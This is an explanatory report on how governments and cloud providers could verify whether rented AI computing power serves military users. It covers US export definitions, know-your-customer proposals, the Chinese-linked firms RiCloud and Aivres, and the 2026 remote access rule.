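# Verifying Military Use of Commercially Rented Computing Power

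## Rented computing power and what counts as military use

Rented computing power, or rented compute, is processing time on chips that someone else owns and houses. The customer reaches the chips over a network and pays by the hour or under a longer contract. Much of the world's work in artificial intelligence (AI) runs this way, because a data centre full of AI chips costs more than most organisations can spend up front. Armed forces can also rent compute, as can the universities and contractors that work for them. Where a law, contract or international agreement limits such renting, someone has to verify compliance. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping to a rule or promise.

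Military use is hard to verify because AI chips are dual-use, with both civilian and military applications. The same rented server can train a model to find tumours in scans or tanks in satellite images. An outsider can often observe who is renting, how much, and roughly what kind of computation is running, but usually has to infer its purpose.

### How renting works

A data centre is a building that houses, powers and cools computers. In an AI data centre, each computer, or server, holds several AI chips, which are processors built for the parallel arithmetic that AI needs. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), such as Nvidia's H100 or B300. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes how a provider, the company that owns or operates the data centre, rents out this hardware. Software divides each server into virtual machines, isolated from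 one another, and assigns them to customers. The provider's management system records which customer used which hardware, and the provider bills customers based on those records. Some customers rent a whole server with none of the provider's software on it, an arrangement known as bare metal. The provider still controls the network around the server but has a harder time measuring what happens inside it. McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves* describes bare metal as the dominant model among neoclouds, the newer firms that specialise in renting out AI chips.

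The customer is whoever rents the computing power. The end user is whoever uses it, and may be a different party, with one or two resellers in between. w.media's *Japan’s Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (2026) reports that Datasection, a Tokyo-listed company that moved from data analytics into AI infrastructure, installs its chips in other companies' buildings, including a Sydney data centre belonging to DigiCo Infrastructure REIT. Almost all its AI income in the year to March 2026, some 30.5 billion yen, came through one intermediary, NauNau Japan. Datasection, citing confidentiality, describes NauNau's end customer only as one of the world's largest cloud service providers. The Financial Times and other outlets have reported that it is the Chinese company Tencent, which Datasection has neither confirmed nor denied. Cloud service providers have customers of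 their own, so a data centre owner in such a chain could know exactly how much power the chips draw and still be four contracts away from the end user.

Renting is cheap by the standards of military budgets. *Neoclouds* (measuredai) cites an index from the research firm SemiAnalysis that put an H100 on a one-year term at about $2.65 an hour in May 2026, up from $1.95 twelve months earlier. At the May 2026 rate, a thousand H100s cost about $1.9 million a month. Supply is a tighter limit than price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of chip in early 2026. Anyone who wants thousands of chips therefore has to commit well ahead. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes Chinese customers who have reserved Southeast Asian capacity for five to seven years. Rentals on that scale involve contracts,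 financing and deliveries that leave records, while a small rental may involve little more than an account and a payment.

What a provider can see also depends on what it is selling. Simmon (2018), in *Evaluation of Cloud Computing Services Based on NIST SP 800-145*, sets out three service levels that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes:

- **Infrastructure as a service (IaaS):** the customer rents raw machines, storage and networks, and runs whatever software it likes on them, down to the operating system.
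- **Platform as a service:** the provider runs the machines and supplies programming tools, and the customer brings its own application.
- **Software as a service:** the provider runs the application as well, and the customer simply uses it.

Paying for answers from a finished AI model is software as a service. Every question passes through the seller's software, so the seller can read it. Renting out raw machines, called infrastructure as a service (IaaS), doesn't give the seller this access, so most of the hard problems of verification concern IaaS.

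Two features of the NIST definition matter at every level. Customers can start machines without dealing with anyone at the provider, and the provider meters what they use. A provider can therefore know almost nothing about a customer while holding an exact record of how much that customer consumed.

Most workloads, the jobs that customers run on AI chips, are training or inference. Training repeatedly runs data through a model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Training a large model uses thousands of chips with fast links between them. Inference runs the finished model on new inputs. It can use one server or many, and it tends to rise and fall with demand. Fine-tuning briefly trains an existing model further to adapt it to a new task, and needs far less computing power than training from scratch.

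### Which military work suits rented chips

Tan judges that autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions still need chips on the spot, but that rented compute is more than sufficient for training the most advanced models and for intelligence analysis. The main reason for the difference is that network connections can be cut or too slow. A drone whose radio link has been jammed cannot reach a data centre in another country, and a missile in its last seconds of flight has no time to wait for a reply from one.

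Other military work can wait. A model can sort through a week of satellite images overnight. Logistics planning, such as deciding which spare parts go to which base, can take minutes or hours, and from outside it looks much like a parcel company's planning. Preparatory cyber work, such as searching code for flaws, needs computing power but can run anywhere. Simulations of weapons or materials also run in batches, but AI chips suit them less well because, as Heim and colleagues point out, AI workloads commonly use lower numerical precision than most scientific computing does.

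Renting computing power puts an armed force's data on someone else's machines, which is a risk to secrecy, especially if the provider answers to a rival government. Tan thinks this is probably why Chinese companies prefer data centres in third countries to those in the United States, where Washington has more power to collect intelligence. Armed forces would therefore probably keep their most sensitive work at home and send the most routine work abroad. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, raise the possibility that a country rents capacity for many small tasks to free its own chips for AI training. Renting could then help an army even if every rented job were harmless in itself.

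The software for a weapon that carries its own chips can still be developed in a data centre. An engineer can train a recognition model on rented chips, copy the finished file onto a small processor in a drone, and close the account. By the time the model guides the drone, the rental is over and the provider has no access left to cut off.

### User, purpose and supply chain

A rule against military use has to say what makes a use military, and there are at least three places to look.

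One definition of military use is any use by an armed force, whatever the job. This is comparatively easy to check, since armed forces are identifiable public bodies, and one that wants to hide its use has to work through somebody else. But the definition includes an army scheduling dental appointments and excludes a private company designing missiles.

A definition by purpose counts computing as military if the work supports weapons or operations. This comes closest to what people are worried about, but it is much harder to apply. Heim and Egan conclude that a seller has no control over how a chip is used once it is sold, whereas control over end use is "possible" with rented compute because the provider can see the volume of computing. Volume is good evidence of a project's scale, and sometimes of its importance, but a large civilian project and a large military one can use the same amount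 of computing.

The remaining option is to follow the supply chain and count the universities and contractors that work for the military, but it is hard to know where to stop. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that builds AI for finance and health, rented about 2,300 advanced Nvidia chips from an Indonesian telecoms company. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, retelling a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that the start-up's founder also heads an AI institute at Fudan University, and that the university had representatives in the negotiations. The servers came from a Californian firm. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* reports that a third of that firm's parent belongs to Inspur, which the US government blacklisted in 2023 over alleged work on Chinese military supercomputers. INF Tech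 told the Journal that it does no research with military applications, and nothing here contradicts that. A loose enough supply-chain definition would still count the rental as military, and a strict one would need a rule on how close a link has to be.

### The definitions in US export law

The US Export Administration Regulations mix these approaches. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the regulations, defines two of the key terms in section 744.21, *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*.

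A "military end use" is incorporation into an item on the US Munitions List, the government's list of weapons and other defence articles, or into items in certain military categories of the Commerce Department's control list. It is also anything that "supports or contributes to" such an item at any stage of its life, from designing and building it to running and maintaining it. Military activity in general therefore doesn't count unless it is connected with military equipment.

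A "military end user" is a country's armed services, its national guard or national police, or a government intelligence or reconnaissance organisation. The term also covers any person or body "whose actions or functions are intended to support" military end uses, so contractors and universities can qualify because of the purpose of their work.

Section 744.22, BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, deals separately with military intelligence. A "military-intelligence end user" is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed services or national guard. The section's examples include the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department and Russia's GRU. A "military-intelligence end use" is the development, production, operation, maintenance or repair of the same kinds of military item, or incorporation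 into them, where those items are meant to support such an organisation. A program that summarises intercepted messages might not be a military-intelligence end use, since it need not involve any of those items. But the section would still apply if the Intelligence Bureau ran the program, because the Bureau is a military-intelligence end user.

Section 744.22 covers every item subject to the regulations. Section 744.21 does the same for Russia and Belarus, but for China it covers only the items on a special list. In *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), BIS proposed to drop that list, extend section 744.21 to all items and to every country under a US arms embargo, and add a control on "military-support end users", a separate category for the supply chain. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 744* shows that the list was still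 in place in August 2026, so BIS had apparently not adopted the plan by then.

A further limitation is that both sections govern the movement of goods, software and technology. BIS had long advised that supplying computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts. The remote access rule of November 2026 departs from that advice for foreign data centres, but its test is where the customer's parent company is headquartered and how much computing power it gets, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

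### Four test cases

The definitions in sections 744.21 and 744.22 are still the obvious ones to try. Suppose an hour of rented chip time were an item like any other and were on the list.

If an army runs its payroll on rented machines, the rental counts as military use because the army is a military end user, even though payroll has at most a remote connection to operating military equipment. If the army instead hires a private bookkeeping firm that rents the same machines and runs the same program, the rental is no longer covered unless the army still counts as the end user. The firm is not an armed service, and its functions are not intended to support a military end use. A supply-chain definition would still cover the rental.

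Suppose researchers at a defence university simulate how an alloy behaves under extreme heat. If the university belongs to the armed forces, it is a military end user by definition. If it is a civilian university with some defence laboratories, it qualifies only if its "actions or functions" are intended to support military end uses, and BIS doesn't specify how much of a university's work must do so. The purpose of the simulation may not resolve the question either, because the alloy could end up in a power-station turbine or a missile, and the researchers themselves may not yet know which. Even an inspector with full access to the code would find only equations for heat and stress, which wouldn't show what the alloy is for.

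*Fine-tuning an open model for target recognition.* A small company downloads a freely available image model and trains it further to pick out armoured vehicles for a drone's targeting system. This is a military end use because the work contributes to the development of a weapon, and it makes the company a military end user even if no military personnel are involved. This is the easiest of the four cases to classify legally, but it may be the hardest to detect. The job might need a single eight-chip server for a week, which costs about $3,600 at the H100 price above. It would also closely resemble civilian work, since training on the same aerial photographs with slightly different labels would produce a model that counts traffic.

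Suppose a meteorological agency rents compute to forecast the weather, and a navy uses the published forecasts to plan its voyages. Few people would call this military use, but a literal reading of section 744.21 might cover the agency. Warships are military items, forecasts contribute to operating them, and the section applies where an item is intended "entirely or in part" for a military end use. BIS could answer that the agency intends to inform the public and that the navy merely benefits. That seems right, but it makes the answer depend on the agency's intent. If the navy paid for extra forecasts along its patrol routes, running the same model on the same chips would look more like military use.

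### Who is checking whom

How much these ambiguities matter depends on who is doing the checking, and with what powers.

A state sometimes polices a rival's access to chips that the state's own firms design or sell. It has legal power over those firms and some leverage over foreign data centres that depend on them, and it can use its intelligence services. The customer has not agreed to this policing and may be actively hiding. The state also depends on others to enforce its rules. One condition of a January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, is that the final recipient of the chips screen out unauthorised remote users. Similarly, Tan expects the burden of vetting renters to fall largely on providers, which earn their income from those renters, because BIS already struggles to enforce its controls on hardware.

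A provider may also enforce its own terms of use, as Microsoft did in 2025 when it disabled some services to a unit within Israel's Ministry of Defense. The provider holds the usage records and, as Heim and Egan stress, can shut off access at any stage. It needs no statute and can define military use as it chooses. But providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run, partly to protect privacy, although Tan says they have the technical means to do so. Heim and colleagues warn that there is no independent check when the provider and the customer are the same company.

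When states check each other under an agreement, both have consented to some inspection, which neither an export regulator nor a provider can count on, but both also have secrets to protect from the inspectors. Neither has legal authority over the other's providers, and each will suspect that those providers obey their own government first. Heim and colleagues (2024) left verification and enforcement between countries to further work. The two governments would also have to negotiate which definition of military use to adopt. They might well prefer a crude promise that their armed forces will not rent certain chips for any purpose, even payroll, to a promise about purposes that neither could check without reading the other's code.

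## Identity checks and access records

Verifying an army's promise to rent no chips would require knowing who every renter was. Most proposals for compute providers borrow know-your-customer (KYC) checks from banks, which use them against money laundering. In a KYC check, the seller establishes who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. A compute provider can then compare the answers with its access logs, which record who connected to an account, when and from where.

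### How a KYC check works

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule on foreign cloud customers, reports that cloud providers normally ask for an email address and a payment method to open an account but otherwise follow no common practice.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes a much fuller check for customers who want very large amounts of computing power. The customer would submit its name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number, and lists of its directors and senior managers. It would also name its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it, and give each one's date of birth, nationality, home address and government ID number.

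The provider then looks the company up in the official register of the country where it claims to be incorporated, and compares the address and directors on file with those on the form. To verify individuals, it can inspect identity documents or consult commercial databases. A payment from a bank account in the company's name also helps, because the bank should already have run its own checks. BIS's proposal would have let each provider choose its methods, as long as it formed a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. Providers would also have had to decide in advance what to do when the information didn't match, such as refusing the account or monitoring it more closely while trying again to verify the customer.

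The provider then screens the company by comparing its name and those of its owners and directors with government lists, such as the US Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Software does this in seconds, but it finds only names that are on the lists, and a new subsidiary's name won't be there even if its parent company's is.

The provider also asks what the computing is for and whether the customer will rent it on to anyone else. Egan and Heim concede that a provider would struggle to verify the stated purpose, but it can still compare the answer with what the customer later orders. If a company said it would run a finished chatbot and then orders thousands of tightly linked chips, which suit training, the provider has a reason to ask again. The provider should also re-check customers whose usage grows. In their advice to the Commerce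 Department, Heim and Egan suggest alerts when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of a set amount of computing. A customer who reached the full amount without passing the check would lose access.

### Proposals to make providers check

Egan and Heim's scheme targets the most advanced AI models. US law would require providers to identify customers who use enough computing to train one, keep records on them, and report high-risk cases to a new unit in the Commerce Department. Signs of high risk would include being on a government list, unclear funding, and owners or board members with significant ties to a "country of concern". Providers could find these customers from billing records without reading their code.

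The scheme's coverage then depends on the threshold. Heim and Egan supported 10^26 operations, the figure in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. They estimate that a training run of that size would occupy at least 48,000 H100 chips for 60 days. The target-recognition job described earlier, with eight chips running for a week, is about 50,000 times smaller. Heim and Egan accept that their scheme would miss dangerous models that need little computing, and leave those to other safeguards. For use below the threshold, they would have providers report every six months the total computing contracted to each region. Those totals would show a surge of small rentals from one country, but not which customers were behind it.

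In January 2024, BIS proposed a broader rule that would have made US IaaS providers verify the identity of every foreign customer, however small, including those on free trials. Providers would have had to collect each customer's name, address, email, telephone number, source of payment and the IP addresses it used to access the account. They would also have had to identify anyone who owned at least 25% of the customer or exercised "substantial control" over it, and to keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used. Separate provisions would have required reports on foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity.

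The rule was aimed at hackers, so it didn't require providers to check whether a customer was military. It also excluded the foreign subsidiaries of American providers, which matters because much of the renting in question happens in Southeast Asia. i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that a provider can't reliably identify its foreign customers without collecting information on all of its customers, including Americans.

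The proposal appears to have stalled. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still classed it as proposed in March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order that the parts about AI training and foreign resellers relied on. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for the 2026 fiscal year does not include the rule among BIS's most important planned actions.

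In 2023, Egan and Heim reviewed the positions of the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia, and described AI bills and consultations but no duty on compute providers to identify their customers. The nearest precedents are in other industries. Heim and colleagues point to airlines, which must verify passengers' identities and sometimes refuse them boarding, and to telecoms companies, which some governments require to keep records of customers' activity.

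The remote access rule of November 2026 introduces know-your-customer (KYC) checks indirectly. National Law Review reports that BIS expects chip exporters to hold records of the checks that foreign data centres run on their customers. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) states that a data centre's refusal to supply the information counts as a warning sign.

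### What access logs add

A KYC check mostly describes the customer at sign-up, while access logs accumulate for as long as the account is open. A typical entry holds the account name, the time and an internet protocol (IP) address, which identifies an online connection and gives its rough location. If a company registered in Singapore always connects from a network in another country, the provider has reason to ask why. Egan and Heim would treat connections from a country of concern, or large data flows to or from one, as signs of risk.

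Customers can also disguise their location easily. Tan notes that a virtual private network, which relays traffic through another machine, can mask the real address. Honest customers use these networks too, and their staff travel. Login times that follow another country's working hours and public holidays may be weak evidence of where the staff are, but automated jobs run all night and some engineers work at night.

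Links between accounts are probably better evidence. Two customers that look unrelated may share a bank card, a telephone number or an administrator. One match can be innocent, since a single IT contractor may look after several firms, but several matches are hard to explain away. Payment records can also be inconsistent with the paperwork. 24 Chasa's *Калифорния обвини двама китайци в незаконно изпращане на чипове на Nvidia*, a Bulgarian newspaper's version of a Reuters report, describes a 2025 prosecution over physical chips, brought against two people behind a Californian company, ALX Solutions. Prosecutors allege that ALX sent more than 20 shipments to freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia, while the money came from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China, including $1 million from one Chinese firm. A computing provider could notice the same kind of mismatch by comparing the payer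 with the named customer.

When a customer rents raw machines, the provider's logs cover the control panel, where the customer orders and starts its servers, but not logins to the servers themselves. The customer's own software controls those logins, and the customer keeps the records. If the customer gives an outside laboratory access, the provider may notice only some additional encrypted traffic.

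Resellers make users harder to identify, because the provider's customer is the reseller and only the reseller's logs separate one user from another. To trace a session, an investigator has to obtain both companies' records before either deletes them. BIS proposed that records be kept for two years to give law enforcement time to act. It complained that malicious users register briefly and move on to new infrastructure, and that some foreign resellers may not track who their users are.

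### Why banks are better placed

US banks must identify their customers and those customers' beneficial owners, examine riskier customers more closely, monitor accounts, and report suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). This Treasury bureau acts as regulator, investigator and intelligence unit. A suspicious-activity report is a lead that falls well short of proof. Much of its value comes from FinCEN's ability to compare it with reports from other banks, since transfers that look ordinary on their own may form a pattern.

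The system took a long time to work even as a reporting system. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 brought a sharp rise in reports, along with more evasion by customers. Some split large transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold, a practice known as structuring, which Congress has since made a crime. The episode is good evidence that penalties produce reports, but the number of filings doesn't show how much money laundering the reports prevent.

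Banks also have international institutions that compute providers have no equivalent of. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets common standards and names countries that fall short of them. The Egmont Group links 166 national financial intelligence units so that they can share information. Egan and Heim warn that US competition law may restrict what compute providers can tell each other about customers. The problem is worse because a transfer between banks leaves a record at both, while a customer can use computing time without a second institution knowing about it.

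Identity checks are expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions in the United States spent $40.7 billion on financial crime compliance in 2022. They expect know-your-customer (KYC) checks for computing to cost far less because so few customers would reach the threshold. That argument is fair if the concern is the largest AI models, but for military use, the savings would come from not checking most of the customers who might matter.

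### Two Chinese-owned firms in California

Knowing a customer's correct identity can still leave a checker far from establishing whether the customer's use is military. In a late 2026 investigation, *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips*, CBS News traced the ownership of two Nvidia partners with help from C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that works from public records.

RiCloud AI is a data centre company in San Jose. It became an Nvidia partner within ten weeks of incorporating in 2025 and has since gained "preferred" status, which brings priority access to advanced chips. Its parent, Yuxing InfoTech, is headquartered in Shenzhen and listed on the stock market in Hong Kong. Yuxing's chief executive and co-owner, Cong Yu, holds a degree in national defence mobilisation from a university run by the Chinese military. The US government has not accused RiCloud or Yuxing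 of wrongdoing.

If a supplier had run the standard check on RiCloud, it would have found a genuine name, incorporation papers and San Jose address. Asking about ownership would have quickly led it to Yuxing, since a listed company publishes its accounts. The supplier might not have learned about Yu's degree, because Egan and Heim's list of questions doesn't cover where executives studied. The degree is weak evidence anyway, since it connects one man with the Chinese military at some point in his life but doesn't show what RiCloud's servers are doing.

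RiCloud rents out chips itself, so its customers matter too. In 2026 it agreed to lease 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips for $120 million to Agencia Comercial Spirits, a company in Taiwan known mainly for selling whisky. Agencia's net income in 2025 was $609,000, about 0.5% of the price. Agencia says its move into data centres is part of a review of opportunities outside whisky. Under Egan and Heim's criteria, a customer whose funding is unclear should have to explain it or lose access.

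RiCloud was badly placed to run a know-your-customer (KYC) check on Agencia, because the same man chaired both Agencia and RiCloud's parent company, Yuxing. CBS News reports that Yuxing's chairman, Li Qiang, had become chairman of Agencia before Agencia made data centre commitments of between $488 million and $598 million. A KYC check assumes that the seller is at arm's length from the buyer. Agencia, a whisky importer, also seems unlikely to need 300 AI servers for itself, so the end user is probably someone further down the supply chain.

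Aivres, which builds servers around Nvidia chips, changed its name from Inspur after the US government blacklisted firms in China's Inspur group in March 2023. Aivres itself is not on the list. A New York Times analysis of trade records, cited by CBS News, put its advanced technology exports to Southeast Asia at $5.6 billion or more from April 2024 to February 2026. The Times reported that its chips went to two companies in Malaysia that provided cloud services to Alibaba and ByteDance. The Pentagon has accused Alibaba of using advanced chips to help the Chinese military. Alibaba denies this, and has won a preliminary injunction in its lawsuit over the resulting blacklisting. These reports link Aivres's blacklisted parent to Alibaba, but do not identify a specific military job.

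Most of the ownership facts were available in corporate filings, but at least for chips sold inside the United States, no rule made a sale's legality depend on them. Tan points out that a sale to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent. A supplier could therefore have learned everything above about RiCloud and still lawfully sold it chips.

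### Ownership rules and shared registers

One way to deal with renamed firms and new subsidiaries is to base restrictions on ownership, which BIS tried in September 2025. Foley Hoag's *Understanding BIS's Affiliates Rule And Compliance Implications* (2025) explains that the rule extended restrictions to any company in which listed entities together held 50% or more, directly or through other companies. A seller that could not determine the ownership had to apply for a licence. Mondaq's *New US Commerce Department Global License Requirements* (2025) estimates that the rule expanded a list of just over 3,000 names to tens of thousands of restricted companies. China retaliated with export restrictions on rare earths, and according to Tan, both governments then suspended their measures under a one-year truce.

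An ownership test with a fixed percentage misses any stake below it. CBS News calls Inspur the parent of Aivres, but PC Gamer reported in its coverage of the INF Tech rental that Inspur owned only a third of the parent company, which a 50% rule would miss. The 25% test in the 2024 proposal is stricter, but it counts only individuals, so a provider would have had to trace Inspur's stake to a person. For holdings under 50%, BIS's advice was to "act with caution" and look for other ties, such as shared board members. The advice is sensible, and following it would have revealed the link between Yuxing and Agencia, but it leaves the decision to a seller with an interest in making the sale.

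Shell companies, which do little or no business of their own, get around ownership rules if nobody records who owns or controls them. Egan and Heim hoped that a new federal register of beneficial owners, due to start in January 2024, would help. In March 2025, however, FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States, which would include a firm like RiCloud, from reporting to the register. Even a complete register would mostly contain what companies choose to declare. Egan and Heim therefore suggest that government investigators also make spot checks, which is realistic while only a few companies rent computing power on a very large scale.

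A university's identity is rarely in doubt, but one legal entity may include a hospital, a physics department and a missile laboratory, all paying from the same bank account. A provider could ask for a separate account for each laboratory and a named person responsible for it. This would improve the records, but the provider would still rely on the university to describe its laboratories honestly. Egan and Heim also list a manager's current post at a research institution in a country of concern as a possible sign of risk. Checking for this would have flagged INF Tech, whose founder heads an institute at Fudan University, but presumably also many companies founded by professors with no military connection.

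A customer can also spread its renting over several providers, so that each sees only a modest account. Heim and Egan propose that providers compare customers who are approaching the threshold, using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the names on both their lists without revealing the rest. This works only if the customer gives both providers the same name, so the comparison would have to cover beneficial owners too. Usage records may also help spot a job divided among providers.

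### Small providers and duties that rise with scale

Many of the firms that the 2024 proposal might have covered lack the compliance departments that large cloud companies have. BIS estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies, with the upper figure assuming that every US telecoms reseller also resold computing. About 99% of those resellers had 500 or fewer employees. The proposal offered them some relief by letting a US reseller adopt its supplier's identification programme. It relied on American providers to enforce checks by foreign resellers. A provider with evidence that a foreign reseller was not running proper checks would have had to end the relationship within 30 days. This depended on the provider discovering the failure, which would have meant losing a customer.

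The usual way to limit the burden of identity checks is to make them stricter as customers rent more computing power. Egan and Heim suggest light checks for all cloud customers and full due diligence for those who cross the computing threshold. Tan would apply strict checks to known listed organisations and their affiliates, and audit any renter above a certain volume. Under either plan, a company that wanted thousands of chips for a year would have to disclose its owners, its source of funds and its purpose. But a small firm training a drone's recognition model for a week would face only the lightest checks. The provider might have a genuine company name and a valid bank card, and no reason to ask for more.

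## United States export rules on remote access

For most of cloud computing's history, US export law put almost no limits on renting out computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controlled where chips went but treated computing time as a service. Between May 2025 and November 2026, it began limiting rentals, first based on military purpose and then based on where a customer is headquartered and how much computing power it gets.

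### Computing time as a service

In 2008 a company asked BIS whether the export rules applied to cloud computing. BIS (2009) replied that they did not, since a provider ships nothing to the user. Providers therefore had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality. The provider was also not the exporter of any results that a foreign customer sent abroad, since the customer got the main benefit from them.

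The one restriction BIS left in place barred Americans from providing, without a licence, a service that they knew would directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. Export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a provider could break this rule without being certain. But the company had told BIS that it couldn't see what its customers were running, and a provider in that position would seldom know enough for the restriction to apply.

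BIS (2014) returned to the opinion when asked about online stores whose customers use software without downloading it. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS reaffirmed its position.

In October 2023 BIS extended its chip controls to exports "for an entity" headquartered in China, even if the chips were going to a third country. The rule did not expressly mention renting. According to a 2026 article in the National Law Review, demand then fell in China and rose in neighboring countries, until Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the top ten importers of AI chips. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimates that renting would increase China's access to advanced AI computing by about 60% if reports that China could rent the equivalent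 of 670,000 H100s are right.

In May 2025 BIS issued a policy statement that targeted the most worrying rentals by their purpose (BIS 2025). A chip exporter might need a licence if it knew that a cloud provider would use the chips to train AI models for a party headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo, and that the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The same applied to chips already in a data centre, and to Americans who supported the training in some other way. BIS also warned that it could put foreign companies on the Entity List for such work even if they had broken no rule.

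The statement had large gaps. It covered training but not inference, so it did not address an intelligence agency that rented chips to run a finished model. It also did not address ordinary military work, such as target recognition for a drone. Its effect depended on someone in the supply chain knowing what the model was for. BIS told companies not to "self-blind", or avoid finding out, but a provider that rents out raw machines does not see its customers' work by default.

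### The conditions on H200 sales to China

In January 2026, BIS began reviewing applications to export some advanced chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The new policy, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), covers chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. Its conditions on military use and remote users are the most detailed that BIS has attached to AI chips.

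The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for a military or military-intelligence end use or end user, as sections 744.21 and 744.22 define them, and that nobody in those categories will get remote access. It must describe to BIS the buyer's know-your-customer (KYC) checks. It must also list every intended remote user that is located or headquartered in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of them.

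If the buyer rents the chips out, two more conditions apply. The buyer and its customers may not pass the weights (parameters) of a model trained on the chips to anyone the exporter hasn't disclosed, unless BIS agrees. They also may not give a prohibited military user remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips. These conditions address a gap in controls on chip access, since a trained model remains useful after the rental ends.

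The exporter and the buyer supply the evidence for all this. BIS requires an independent American laboratory to test samples from each shipment, but the laboratory checks how powerful the chips are, not who uses them. BIS promises to confirm the exporters' statements "routinely", by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, concludes that the conditions remain difficult to audit and enforce once the chips are in China.

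One of the conditions is much easier to check. The total computing power of any chip model sent to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what the maker has shipped to American customers. BIS can check this against sales and shipping records, without knowing what happens inside a Chinese data centre.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority over computing rentals by adding remote access to the activities it can license and penalise, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. Two Republicans and two Democrats back the Senate version.

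The two versions differ in which services they cover. IAPS explains that the Senate text covers only infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the renting of raw machines. BIS would have power over a Chinese laboratory that trained a model on bare H100s, but not if the laboratory trained the same model through a managed platform. IAPS recommends adding such platforms. The House text appears to also cover finished software, which could let BIS control who may use American AI models over the internet.

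The Senate had not passed the bill by 18 November 2026, when WilmerHale reviewed its status, and the administration had already acted without it. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

### How the remote access rule works

The remote access rule took effect on 19 November 2026 as section 744.24 of the export regulations. Suppose an American firm receives an order for AI servers from a data centre in Australia.

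The seller must first find out whether the data centre serves, or will serve, any covered customers. These are companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. A Shanghai company's subsidiary in Singapore is covered because of its parent. Access through an intermediary also counts. According to Jones Day, access by an unrestricted company can count too if it uses the chips to train or supply AI models for a covered one.

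The next step is to add up the computing power of all the chips that covered customers can access. The regulations measure this power as total processing performance (TPP), and the seller needs a licence if the aggregate TPP is more than 12,000,000. A chip's TPP is twice its peak rate of multiply-and-add operations, in trillions per second, times the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, which corresponds to about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

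The sum also covers "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. An operator therefore can't stay under the threshold by dividing one cloud among several buildings. But if a customer rents 700 H100s from each of two unconnected providers, it has 1,400 in total, and its rentals put neither provider over the threshold.

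The seller needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use, which again includes awareness of a high probability. To show that it lacks such knowledge, the seller must obtain details of the data centre's own KYC checks, including whether people or companies in Macau or the embargoed countries own or control any of the data centre's customers. If the Australian data centre refuses to answer, or can't, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. This presumption is an attempt to reverse the effect of the 2009 opinion, under which a provider was safer the less it knew.

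The restriction stays with the chips after the sale. If the data centre has no covered customers when it buys the servers but signs up a large Chinese one two years later, it must get a licence itself. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within a foreign country, even though nobody has moved the servers. Sellers who ship without a licence must warn buyers about this. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule also binds later owners, and that building the American chips into a foreign-made system doesn't exempt them.

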